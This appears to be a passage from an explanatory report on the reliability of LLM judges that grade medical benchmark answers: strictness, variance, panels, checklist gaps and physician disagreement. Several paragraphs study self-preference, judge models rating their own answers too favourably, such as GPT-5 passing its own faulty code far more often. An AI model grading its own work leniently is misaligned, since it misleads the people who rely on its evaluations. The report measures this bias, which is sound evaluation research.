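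Single grades can be less steady. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, had three judges score diagnoses for South African hospital patients from 1 to 5, and repeated the scoring 30 times for three of the cases. The standard deviation between runs averaged 0.10 for o3's scores on patient safety, but it was 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on lists of possible diagnoses. Variation of that size can easily turn a 3 into a 4, but it would move the average over 300 cases by only about 0.03 points. Rerunning the judges would not close the gap between their average scores and the physicians', which were roughly half a point higher.

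Chance therefore matters most for small groups of cases, such as ten patients with one rare disease, and for models whose scores are almost equal. In their seed tests, Pakull and colleagues also found that chance alone can change an individual verdict.

### Strict and lenient judges

The judges in the Rwandan study differed from the clinicians in opposite directions:

| Judge | Strictness compared with clinicians (odds ratio) | Criteria on which it matched them, out of 11 | Odds ratio for answers from its own family |
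|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Much stricter (0.33) | 2 | 1.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Similar (0.88) | 4 | No Claude answers to grade |
| MedGemma | More lenient | 3 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS | More lenient | 0 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Much more lenient (5.81) | 1 | 1.66 |

An odds ratio above 1 in the second column means the judge tended to give higher scores than the clinicians. If clinicians would give an answer full marks half the time, then at these odds ratios Gemini would do so about 85% of the time and GPT-5 about 25%. Claude came closest to the clinicians overall, partly because it was too strict on some criteria and too lenient on others, so its errors offset each other in the average.

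A judge's strictness also depends on what it is grading. GPT-5 graded more harshly when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, while MedGemma graded more leniently. Gemini favoured long answers far more than the clinicians did, so it would give a wordy model an advantage. That preference should matter less when the answer is a one-line diagnosis.

A Chinese benchmark shows what happens to published scores when one judge replaces another. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, present 2,500 clinical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Their main judge is GPT-5.1 with a strict prompt. Their alternative is Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that they trained on physicians' verdicts. They compared both judges with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 models:

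| Judge | Agreement with physicians (macro-F1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, strict prompt | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.826 |

Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for criteria that an answer meets and one for criteria that it misses, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. It was much stricter than the physicians, and even the untrained small model agreed with them slightly more. The trained judge's advantage may not fully carry over to new cases. The researchers split the data by model, so they tested the judge on answers from models it had not seen in training, but possibly on the same cases and criteria.

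On the full benchmark, switching from GPT-5.1 to the trained judge raised every model's share of criteria met, by an average of 8.7 percentage points. That is a large change compared with the 12.5 points between the best and worst models when GPT-5.1 is the judge. The ranking changed less. GPT-5.2 stayed first, two of the top three models stayed in the top three, and four of the top five stayed in the top five. The reported rank correlation (a Kendall's tau of 0.636) implies that 10 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. Readers could trust first place more than the order of the models in the middle, and these scores are not comparable with those from a different judge.

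### When judges are strict about different things

If one judge were simply stricter than another, it would lower every model's score by a similar amount and leave the ranking intact. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, found a different pattern. They gave four models 40 invented cases of vascular disease, most of which required the choice of a treatment device. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, two of the models being tested, then graded every answer on six criteria worth up to 2 points each. The maximum total was 480:

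| Model being graded | Total from Claude | Total from GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 (95%) | 409 (85%) | −46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 (92%) | 446 (93%) | +5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 (90%) | 273 (57%) | −158 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 (56%) | 301 (63%) | +31 |

GPT-4o gave totals that were 42 points lower than Claude's on average. No single correction would make the two judges agree, because they also ranked the models differently. Gemini came third when Claude graded the answers and last when GPT-4o did.

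Much of the gap for Gemini comes from 15 errors in which it mixed up the cases and answered about the wrong patient. Claude still gave these answers credit for clinical reasoning, while GPT-4o gave them close to zero on several criteria. Dinc and Ardic consider both approaches defensible, but in a diagnostic benchmark an answer about the wrong patient is wrong even if it is well argued.

Claude and GPT-4o gave Llama similar totals only because their larger disagreements on individual criteria partly cancelled out. Claude gave Llama 0 out of 80 points for acknowledging uncertainty and alternatives, while GPT-4o gave it 37. Claude gave Llama all 80 points for avoiding factual errors, while GPT-4o gave it 43.

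No physician graded the answers, so the study can't show which judge was more accurate. Each judge graded every answer only once, so chance could explain a 5-point difference between two totals, though it is unlikely to explain a 158-point one. Dinc and Ardic also report an intraclass correlation of 0.153, where 1 would mean identical scores for every case. This figure is less reliable than the totals because they had lost some of GPT-4o's scores for individual cases and reconstructed them.

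### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A judge model may give its own answers high grades because it favours them, because it grades all answers leniently, or because the answers are good. To separate these explanations, we can compare its grades with other judges' grades, both on its own answers and on other models' answers. Suppose judge A accepts 70% of its own answers and other judges accept 60% of the same answers. If A's acceptance rate for other models' answers is also 10 points higher than the other judges' rate, A is lenient but shows no self-preference. If A and the other judges agree on other models' answers, the 10-point gap on A's own answers is self-preference.

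In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), five models filled in a missing term in each of 3,800 medical exam questions. Those five and four other models then judged the answers. Four of the five accepted their own answers more often than judges from other families accepted the same answers, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. Qwen3-4B accepted its own answers 4.4 points less often. These figures are not adjusted for each judge's general leniency, so true self-preference could be smaller if a judge was lenient towards all answers, or larger if it was strict.

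In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) calculated how often a judge wrongly marks a criterion as met for its own answers and for answers from unrelated models, then divided the first rate by the second. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge is. They applied this to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released with criteria written by physicians. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54, while Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, meaning it made this error less often on its own answers. Of the twelve judges, six had ratios clearly above 1, four had ratios clearly below 1, and two showed no clear preference.

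Self-preference moved some models' scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, and GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points. These estimates treat the majority vote of five other judges as the correct grade. If GPT-5 graded one of its own answers correctly and the majority did not, the difference still counts as self-preference.

A test with programming tasks avoids this problem, because running the code shows whether an answer is correct. GPT-5's verdicts in that test were 97% accurate, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as unrelated models' faulty code. High overall accuracy therefore does not rule out self-preference, though the result may not apply to medicine.

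The evidence on diagnoses is more reassuring. Rouillard and colleagues found that their judges scored diagnoses from their own developer's models at most 0.041 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference compatible with zero. Those judges had the physicians' diagnoses and reasoning to grade against, which may have limited bias. But the German judges also had a reference answer, so a reference may not be enough to prevent bias. In the vascular study, each judge ranked the other's answers above its own.

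In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o's ratings of medical answers differed markedly from doctors'. This is the clearest warning from physicians' preferences, but it is hard to interpret. The study compared GPT-4o with two medical models from John Snow Labs, the company that ran it. Doctors who didn't know which model had written each answer preferred the smaller medical model's summaries of clinical text on factual accuracy 47% of the time and GPT-4o's 25% of the time.

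Kocaman and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o recognised and favoured its own answers, but they did not test this. They also mention that GPT-4o, as judge, still preferred the smaller medical model, which is hard to reconcile with strong self-preference. The doctors agreed poorly with one another on factual accuracy, so even an unbiased rater would probably have disagreed with them.

Choosing a judge from a developer whose models are not in the test avoids direct self-preference. If the judge does share a developer with a tested model, repeating the grading with a different judge can at least show which results depend on the choice of judge. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.2 came first under both GPT-5.1 and the Qwen-based judge, so its lead does not depend on a judge from its own family. Qwen3.5 Plus entered the top three only under the Qwen-based judge, which could reflect family preference or a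 closer match with the physicians' standards. The published comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Judges rarely decline to give a verdict

A judge's mistakes would matter less if the judge passed doubtful answers to a physician. Philipp and colleagues let judges and physicians choose "abstain" when they lacked the expertise to decide. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers overall.

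The two judges that agreed best with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained in 19,000 verdicts each. On a subset that all ten physicians graded, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with their majority verdict (kappa 0.694) almost as well as individual physicians agreed with the other nine (average kappa 0.709). It still disagreed with the majority on about 12% of the answers and flagged none of them for review.

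More abstentions would not necessarily help. The two judges that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, were the least accurate and did not consistently abstain more on harder questions. The instruction was also about missing expertise rather than the chance of being wrong, so a knowledgeable model might have had little reason to abstain. The "NONE" option in *ROUNDS* likewise helps only if the judge uses it for doubtful answers.

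### What a panel of judges can fix

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several judges and average their grades or take the majority verdict. This works well when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of answers, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on 2.8%, compared with 10% if all three make the same mistakes.

When judges are combined, one judge's strictness can also offset another's leniency, but the result depends on how much weight each judge gets. In the Rwandan study, the best panel gave Claude 45% of the weight, Gemini 38% and MedGemma 16%. It matched the clinicians on five of the eleven criteria, compared with four for Claude alone. A panel that weighted all five judges equally matched them on only one, though its distance from the clinicians' scores hardly changed between English and Kinyarwanda. Williams and colleagues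 chose the best panel's weights to fit the clinicians' scores for the same answers, so even its small gain over Claude alone might disappear on new answers.

A panel of judges can reduce self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own answers, because the model that wrote the answer has only one vote. Pombal and colleagues tested this on general writing instructions that a program could check, such as a ban on commas. Combining judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Including good judges helped more than including many families.

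Combining judges into a panel cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. The Rwandan clinicians found demographic bias in some answers, but virtually every judge model gave every answer a perfect score on that criterion. Combining the scores with equal or adjusted weights did not solve the problem, because the judges almost never disagreed.

Rouillard and colleagues found shared errors where mistakes are more dangerous, on diagnoses that physicians had rated as risky for the patient. They counted a severe error when a judge rated such a diagnosis at least three points safer than the physicians had. The published rates imply that there were about 95 of these diagnoses, with five severe errors by Claude Opus 4.1, seven by Gemini 2.5 Pro and three by o3. If the errors had been independent, the expected number of diagnoses on which two or more judges made a severe error would have been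 less than one, but there were five. The average of the three judges' scores was severely wrong on four diagnoses, one more than o3 alone.

The judges did not cause all of these errors. In one case, the physicians were worried about how a stroke would be managed in a young patient, but the researchers had not given the judges the patient's age, and adding more judges would not supply it. In another, the physicians marked an answer down for omitting tuberculosis although the answer mentioned it, so the judges may have graded it correctly.

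Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much independent information a panel contains:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is worth k independent votes if r is 0, but only one if r is 1. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

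The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. In the German medical study, Philipp and colleagues also found almost no gain from a panel. They tried combinations of seven judges, and the best panel of five reached a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even this tiny advantage is probably overstated, because they chose and tested the panel on the same answers.

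The best argument for a panel is that researchers may not know which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first test, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would on average. Finding the best judge requires a sample with trusted answers. A medical benchmark that has such a sample may gain more from choosing one good judge than from adding several weaker ones.

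Judges from different developers can still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges of general text provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and that neither model family nor prompt style offered a simple explanation for the shared errors. Shared errors also make disagreement less useful as a warning sign. In Kohli's first test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. A medical benchmark that sent only split votes to physicians would miss such errors.

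## How reliable is grading by checklist for longer medical answers?

The leading method for grading longer answers, such as advice to a patient, follows HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. For each conversation, physicians write a checklist of criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each, and a judge decides separately whether the answer meets each one. HealthBench drew on 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its judge is GPT-4.1, which performed best in OpenAI's own comparison of judges.

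### From criteria to a score

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a six-week-old baby with a temperature of 39°C. In clear, simple language, a model tells the parent to take the baby to hospital today and not to give aspirin, but adds that the fever is probably just a cold. An invented checklist would score the answer like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|
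| Tells the parent to take the baby to hospital today | +9 | yes | +9 |
| Warns against aspirin | +5 | yes | +5 |
| Asks whether the baby is feeding | +4 | no | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | yes | +2 |
| Suggests that the fever is probably harmless | −8 | yes | −8 |
| **Total** | 20 available | | 8 |

The score is 8 out of 20, or 40%, because the 20 available points include only the positive ones. If the judge overlooks the false reassurance, the score rises to 80%. If it wrongly marks the language as too technical, the score falls to 30%. One wrong verdict can therefore change a case's score by 10 or 40 percentage points.

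For a negative criterion, "met" means that the answer contains the error. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the HealthBench grading prompt, which includes a warning about this, with examples. A judge biased against marking criteria as "met" is therefore strict about requirements but lenient about errors.

Now suppose that the answer also recommends ten times the normal dose of paracetamol. No criterion mentions the dose, so the score stays at 40% even if all five verdicts are right. This is a gap in the checklist, and a better judge would not close it, because it would still be answering the same five questions. Leniency and gaps both raise scores, but they need different remedies:

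| Problem | Effect on the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge overlooks an error that a criterion names | Too high | A better judge |
| The judge credits a requirement that the answer does not meet | Too high | A better judge |
| No criterion names the error | Too high | A new criterion or a separate fact check |
| The judge overlooks a requirement that the answer meets | Too low | A better judge |
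| The criterion itself is wrong | Too high or too low | A corrected criterion |

In most validations, physicians and the judge grade the same criteria. Comparing their grades can reveal the judge's mistakes, but not whether the medical answers contain errors that no criterion covers.

### Measuring agreement with macro-F1

If an answer meets most of its criteria, a judge that always says "met" will agree with physicians most of the time. HealthBench's comparison with physicians therefore uses macro-F1. Suppose that physicians and a judge grade 100 criteria:

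| | Physicians: met | Physicians: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: met** | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| **Judge: not met** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The F1 score for each verdict is twice the number of criteria on which both sides gave that verdict, divided by the sum of the two sides' totals:

- F1 for "met" = (2 × 76) / (80 + 88) = 0.90
- F1 for "not met" = (2 × 8) / (20 + 12) = 0.50
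- Macro-F1 = (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70

Overall agreement is 84%, even though the judge marked 12 of the 20 unmet criteria as met. A judge that marked every criterion as met would reach 80% agreement, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

Hisada and colleagues ran a small check of judges against the labels of HealthBench's own physicians on 52 cases. Judges using the English prompt agreed with the physicians slightly less (macro-F1 of 0.667 to 0.674) than the physicians agreed with each other (0.728), and the physicians often disagreed on these criteria too.

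### Strict judges in a Japanese version

*JHealthBench-L* mainly adapts 79 HealthBench consultations, with 1,022 criteria, to Japanese medical practice. To test possible judges, two physicians independently graded one model's answer to each consultation. A physician-led group then settled their disagreements, producing reference verdicts on 997 criteria. Before that, the two physicians had agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria where their grades could be compared directly (Cohen's kappa 0.512).

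The researchers tried nine combinations of judge model and reasoning setting. Six of them appear below, with case scores on a scale where 100 is full marks:

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average error in case score | Average size of error, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | −4.6 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −8.7 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | −14.1 | 18.4 |
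| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | −8.0 | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | −19.2 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −21.9 | 26.1 |
| One physician against another | 0.756 | | 23.5 |

All nine judges gave lower scores than the physicians' reference, as GPT-5.1 did in *ClinConsensus*.

Macro-F1 does not show how strict a judge is. Qwen3.8-27B with medium reasoning and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have almost the same macro-F1, and both score answers too low, but Sonnet does so by more than twice as much. Replacing the best judge, Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, with GPT-6.1-Sol would lower the average score for these answers by about 17 points. Qwen3.8-27B is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, yet it did better than the most expensive model. It did worse when it reasoned first.

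Every judge had a higher macro-F1 against the verdicts settled by a group than the two physicians had against each other. This comparison favors the judges, because each physician was compared with another individual instead of with the group's verdicts. Against the group's verdicts, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any judge, but this comparison favors the physicians, because their own verdicts helped to form the reference. A fair test would need other physicians who had no part in forming it.

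Even the best judge's score for a single case was off by 14 points on average, although such errors partly cancel when a benchmark averages scores across cases.

### A judge that missed half of what physicians found

The average error in a case score combines a judge's mistakes about whether an answer meets requirements with its mistakes about whether the answer contains errors. Figures in *NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) help to explain how these two kinds of mistake can shift the score in opposite directions. Its checklists cover 103 questions about patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. An answer can earn 10 points for meeting requirements. It loses 2 points for each major error and 1 for each minor error, but cannot score below zero.

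Physicians and four judges graded the same 1,013 criteria for 54 answers. Sensitivity here concerns the criteria that physicians marked as met, and specificity the rest:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | Marked as met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.6% | 0.547 | about 75% | about 80% | about 45% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.8% | 0.544 | about 66% | about 87% | about 37% |
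| Qwen3-30B | 76.9% | 0.538 | about 80% | about 75% | about 50% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 0.387 | 51.8% | 85.8% | 31% |

The approximate figures follow from each judge's agreement and kappa and the physicians' totals of 456 criteria met and 557 not met. The physicians marked 45% as met, almost the same share as GPT-4.1. Three of the judges have nearly equal kappas, but Qwen3.6-27B marks too few criteria as met and Qwen3-30B marks too many.

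GPT-OSS-120B, which produced the benchmark's published scores, missed almost half of the criteria that physicians considered met. Of the 1,013 criteria, 599 were requirements and 414 were errors. Missing a requirement made a score too low and missing an error made it too high, so the judge's low sensitivity does not show whether the published scores are too low or too high overall. It does cast doubt on the published error counts. GPT-5.1 had the best score, 58.4 out of 100, and the judge found a major error in 14.6% of its answers. The true share could be considerably higher if the judge missed errors as often as it missed requirements.

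The grading prompt may have contributed by favouring "not met" in doubtful cases. It tells the judge to answer "false" when an answer only partly meets a requirement, or when the judge cannot point to the specific words that contain an error.

The judges' ranking also depended on which answers were checked. GPT-OSS-120B came last in the larger check, but it agreed with physicians the most of the four judges, at 81.4%, in a separate check on 548 criteria that deliberately included disputed and safety-sensitive answers. The larger check covers only six patient cases, so its ranking might not hold on other cases either.

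### Inserting errors into answers

Farrow and colleagues tested what checklists miss by putting a single error into an otherwise unchanged answer and grading both versions. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Another model inserted one of 13 kinds of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, without seeing the checklist, so some errors contradicted a criterion and others fell outside the checklist. An automatic check and a third model confirmed that the intended error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's care.

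The researchers used three benchmarks, each with its own criteria and usual judge. Two of them are LiveMedBench, a regularly updated set of medical cases, and HealthBench Professional, which contains tasks for clinicians.

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
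| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

In every benchmark, the most common result was no change. HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample, so errors can go unnoticed much more easily.

Some scores probably fell by chance. An inserted error should rarely improve an answer, so most of the 11.2% of HealthBench scores that rose probably did so because the judge's verdicts vary randomly. If chance lowers scores as often as it raises them, only about 20% of the inserted errors caused a score to fall.

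The kind of error made a large difference on HealthBench:

| Inserted error | Score fell | Score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care | 72.8% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 5.6% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 11.6% |
| Invented study, statistic or guideline | 18.8% | 15.6% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 15.8% | 12.3% |

Physicians writing a checklist can predict that urgency will matter for a patient with chest pain, but they can't list every wrong number a model might produce. Wrong doses and thresholds are also among the errors that clinicians most consistently considered important. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and 80.3% of their reviews concluded that the error could change the diagnosis or management.

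The remaining fifth matters for interpreting the results, because missing a harmless error is not a failure of the checklist. The errors were also artificial, and a model's own mistakes may be of different kinds, so these percentages do not measure how much real HealthBench scores are inflated. They still show that a high score is weak evidence that an answer contains no dangerous mistakes.

### Is the judge or the checklist at fault?

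An unchanged score can mean either that no criterion covered the error or that the judge overlooked it. Farrow and colleagues had three judges grade the same 2,039 HealthBench pairs, which helps distinguish these explanations. The table gives the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher, counting each tie as half. A judge that could not tell the two answers apart would score 50%.

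| Inserted error | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 69% | 85% | 74% |
| Extra diagnosis without evidence | 51% | 78% | 63% |
| Wrong dose | 56% | 63% | 58% |
| Wrong threshold | 55% | 54% | 54% |

Gemini used the same checklists as GPT-4.1 but was much better at penalising unsupported extra diagnoses. The checklists therefore can't fully explain GPT-4.1's failure on those errors, although the comparison rests on only 41 pairs. All three judges did little better than chance on answers with wrong thresholds, which suggests that few criteria mentioned the numbers involved.

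The three judges agreed well on individual criteria and poorly on whole answers. For the altered answers, any two judges gave the same verdict on 85% to 90% of criteria, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.80. They agreed on whether the error had lowered, raised or not changed the score for only 51% to 59% of the pairs of original and altered answers, with kappas of 0.20 to 0.32. A score usually stays the same only if the judge repeats every verdict. If each verdict independently had a 3% chance of changing, an answer with 11 criteria would have a 28% chance of at least one change.

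Judges graded specific criteria more reliably than general ones. HealthBench includes some criteria that many questions share and others that physicians wrote for a single question. Kappas between judges ranged from 0.31 to 0.61 for the shared criteria and from 0.75 to 0.82 for the single-question criteria. A judge has to rely on its own medical knowledge to decide whether an answer is broadly accurate, but it can check directly whether the answer names a particular drug.

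Adding criteria does not solve the problem by itself. Among HealthBench questions with the fewest criteria, 88% of the score changes went in the right direction, compared with 68% among those with the most. Longer checklists produced fewer ties, but many of the extra changes were noise.

Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each kind of error. The judge then caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training. Also, in practice nobody knows in advance which errors to list.

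Another method checked each claim in an answer against web search results. On 380 HealthBench pairs where the checklist had given both versions the same score, this method flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals, but flagging that many answers still leaves physicians with a lot to review.

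### Criteria that are themselves wrong

A grade can also be wrong because the criterion is bad, even if the judge applies it correctly. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues fixed during their final checks came from HealthBench itself. One criterion deducted 8 points for good advice about what to do as an ambulance arrives. The full text of another was "Uses heavily technical terms like." In a case about an antidepressant, an answer could both gain 7 points and lose 10 for the same suggestion about skipping or splitting doses, apparently because several physicians had contributed to one checklist.

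Other criteria were correct only in certain countries. In a Brazilian case about chest pain, a criterion worth 9 points required Brazil's emergency numbers. The researchers translated the case into Japanese and collected 54 answers from 18 models. None met that criterion, but 48 met it once the researchers replaced the Brazilian numbers with Japan's, 119. The score of one answer from Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 51% to 84% after they adapted the whole checklist.

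Across all 79 cases, adapting the checklists and some of the conversations raised the models' average score by 2.7 points and left their ranking largely unchanged. But in cases where the conversation stayed the same, the judge changed 17.7% of its verdicts when a criterion was reworded, compared with 7.3% when it graded an unchanged criterion again. A benchmark can therefore rank models reasonably well and still give misleading results about particular answers.

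### A judge that closely matched physicians

The most favourable evidence comes from *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026). At two Mayo Clinic sites, 112 patients asked an AI assistant about preparing for and recovering from surgery. Two physicians independently reviewed each of the 1,285 exchanges and settled any disagreements, with a third physician's help if necessary. The LLM judge then classified the same exchanges.

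This judge follows a decision tree instead of adding up points. It first checks whether the assistant should answer the question. If so, it checks whether the answer is accurate, complete and safe. If not, it checks whether the assistant properly declined or redirected the patient. It then assigns the exchange to one of four categories. Its category matched the physicians' in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852.

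Combining the categories into right and wrong responses gives these results:

| | Physicians: right | Physicians: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: right** | 878 | 35 | 913 |
| **Judge: wrong** | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| **Total** | 928 | 357 | 1,285 |

The judge's sensitivity was 94.6% and its specificity was 90.2%. It was slightly too strict, putting the assistant's accuracy at 71.1% when the physicians put it at 72.2%. The judge and the assistant both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but there was no sign that this made the judge lenient overall.

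Several features of the study probably helped. The judge could consult approved clinical guidance, including the passages the assistant had retrieved. Its prompt contained worked examples and rules for borderline cases, which physicians had refined using 132 simulated questions. The researchers then left the prompt unchanged for the real patients, so tuning to the test data does not explain the good result.

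The physicians and the judge also assessed each response as a whole, so a dangerous dose could count against a response even if nobody had predicted it. This avoids the main weakness of a fixed checklist, but a single verdict does not separate a minor omission from a serious mistake. The results also cover only one assistant with a limited role, and a judge with less guidance might do worse on open-ended advice. Even in this limited setting, the judge passed 35 of the 357 responses that physicians considered wrong, or about one in ten.

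## What does agreement with physicians show when physicians disagree?

The checks described so far treat physicians' grades as correct, but physicians often grade the same answer differently. The two residents in *ROUNDS* agreed on 84.6% of diagnoses, and the two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* agreed on 75.6% of criteria. Researchers therefore often compare a judge's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another, and trust the judge if the two figures are close. Close figures show that the judge disagrees with a physician about as often as another physician would, but the accuracy the benchmark reports could still be wrong, because a judge's errors may all shift the score in the same direction, while physicians' disagreements can largely cancel out in an average.

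### Where the disagreement comes from

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studies why physicians disagree, using 60,896 HealthBench verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer meets a criterion. The verdicts cover 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, 94% of which had exactly two graders. The graders gave conflicting verdicts on 22.5% of the pairs.

The researchers divided the variation in the verdicts among three sources:

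| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The physician (some accept more than others) | 2.4% |
| The criterion (some are easier to meet) | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 81.8% in the last row combines disagreement between physicians with differences between good and bad answers that both physicians recognised, because the statistical model has no term for the answer itself. The rate of conflicting verdicts gives a better estimate of disagreement. With two graders, the variance within a case is half that rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 60% of the variation.

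Little of this disagreement has a known cause. The choice of criterion explains only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The rate did not differ significantly between any two medical specialties. A program that used features such as answer length predicted conflicting verdicts only slightly better than chance.

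Missing information made the clearest difference to how often physicians disagreed. They gave conflicting verdicts in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Benchmark designers could therefore reduce some disagreement by adding the missing details, but missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

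Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### How one judge scored both 83% and 51%

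In a review of 134 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues examined 13 that reported how often the judge agreed with experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies that reported it. They did not combine these results into one estimate because the studies differed in task, judge and human standard. In one study, the same judge's agreement was 83% by one standard and 51% by another.

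*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, with four medical experts. The model and the experts each read 246 pairs of summaries and decided which summary in each pair was better or whether the two were tied. The model matched at least one expert on 83% of the pairs but matched the experts' majority verdict on only about 51%.

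The first standard is easier to meet because every additional verdict among the experts gives the judge another way to be right:

| The four experts' verdicts | Judge matches at least one expert with | Judge matches the majority with |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | A | A |
| A, A, A, B | A or B | A |
| A, A, B, tie | A, B or tie | one verdict only, set by the voting rule |

In the last row, the judge meets the first standard whatever it answers. All four experts agreed on only 19% of pairs, and at least three agreed on 54%. Given that spread, a judge that picked one of the three verdicts at random would match at least one expert on 60% to 76% of pairs, and it would match the majority on 33%. Much of the drop from 83% to 51% therefore comes from the change in standard.

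The 51% is only slightly higher than the score a judge would get by always answering "tie", because the experts' combined verdict was a tie on an average of 48.5% of pairs.

The looser standard, agreement with at least one expert, is useful for finding verdicts that no expert supports. GPT-4 matched none of the four experts on 42 pairs. It called a tie on 35 of these, and on the other 7 it preferred a summary that none of the experts preferred. But adding experts can only raise this agreement rate, so it isn't comparable to agreement with a majority or with a single physician.

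### How the question changes agreement

Measured agreement between physicians can also depend on how fine the grading scale is. In *MedEvoEval*, two physicians independently graded the diagnoses in 80 outputs on the benchmark's five levels. They chose the same level for 57 outputs (71.25%). If the top two levels count as correct and the other three as wrong, they agreed on 73 outputs (91.25%, with a kappa of 0.824). In 16 of their 23 disagreements, the two levels they chose were both correct or both wrong under this grouping.

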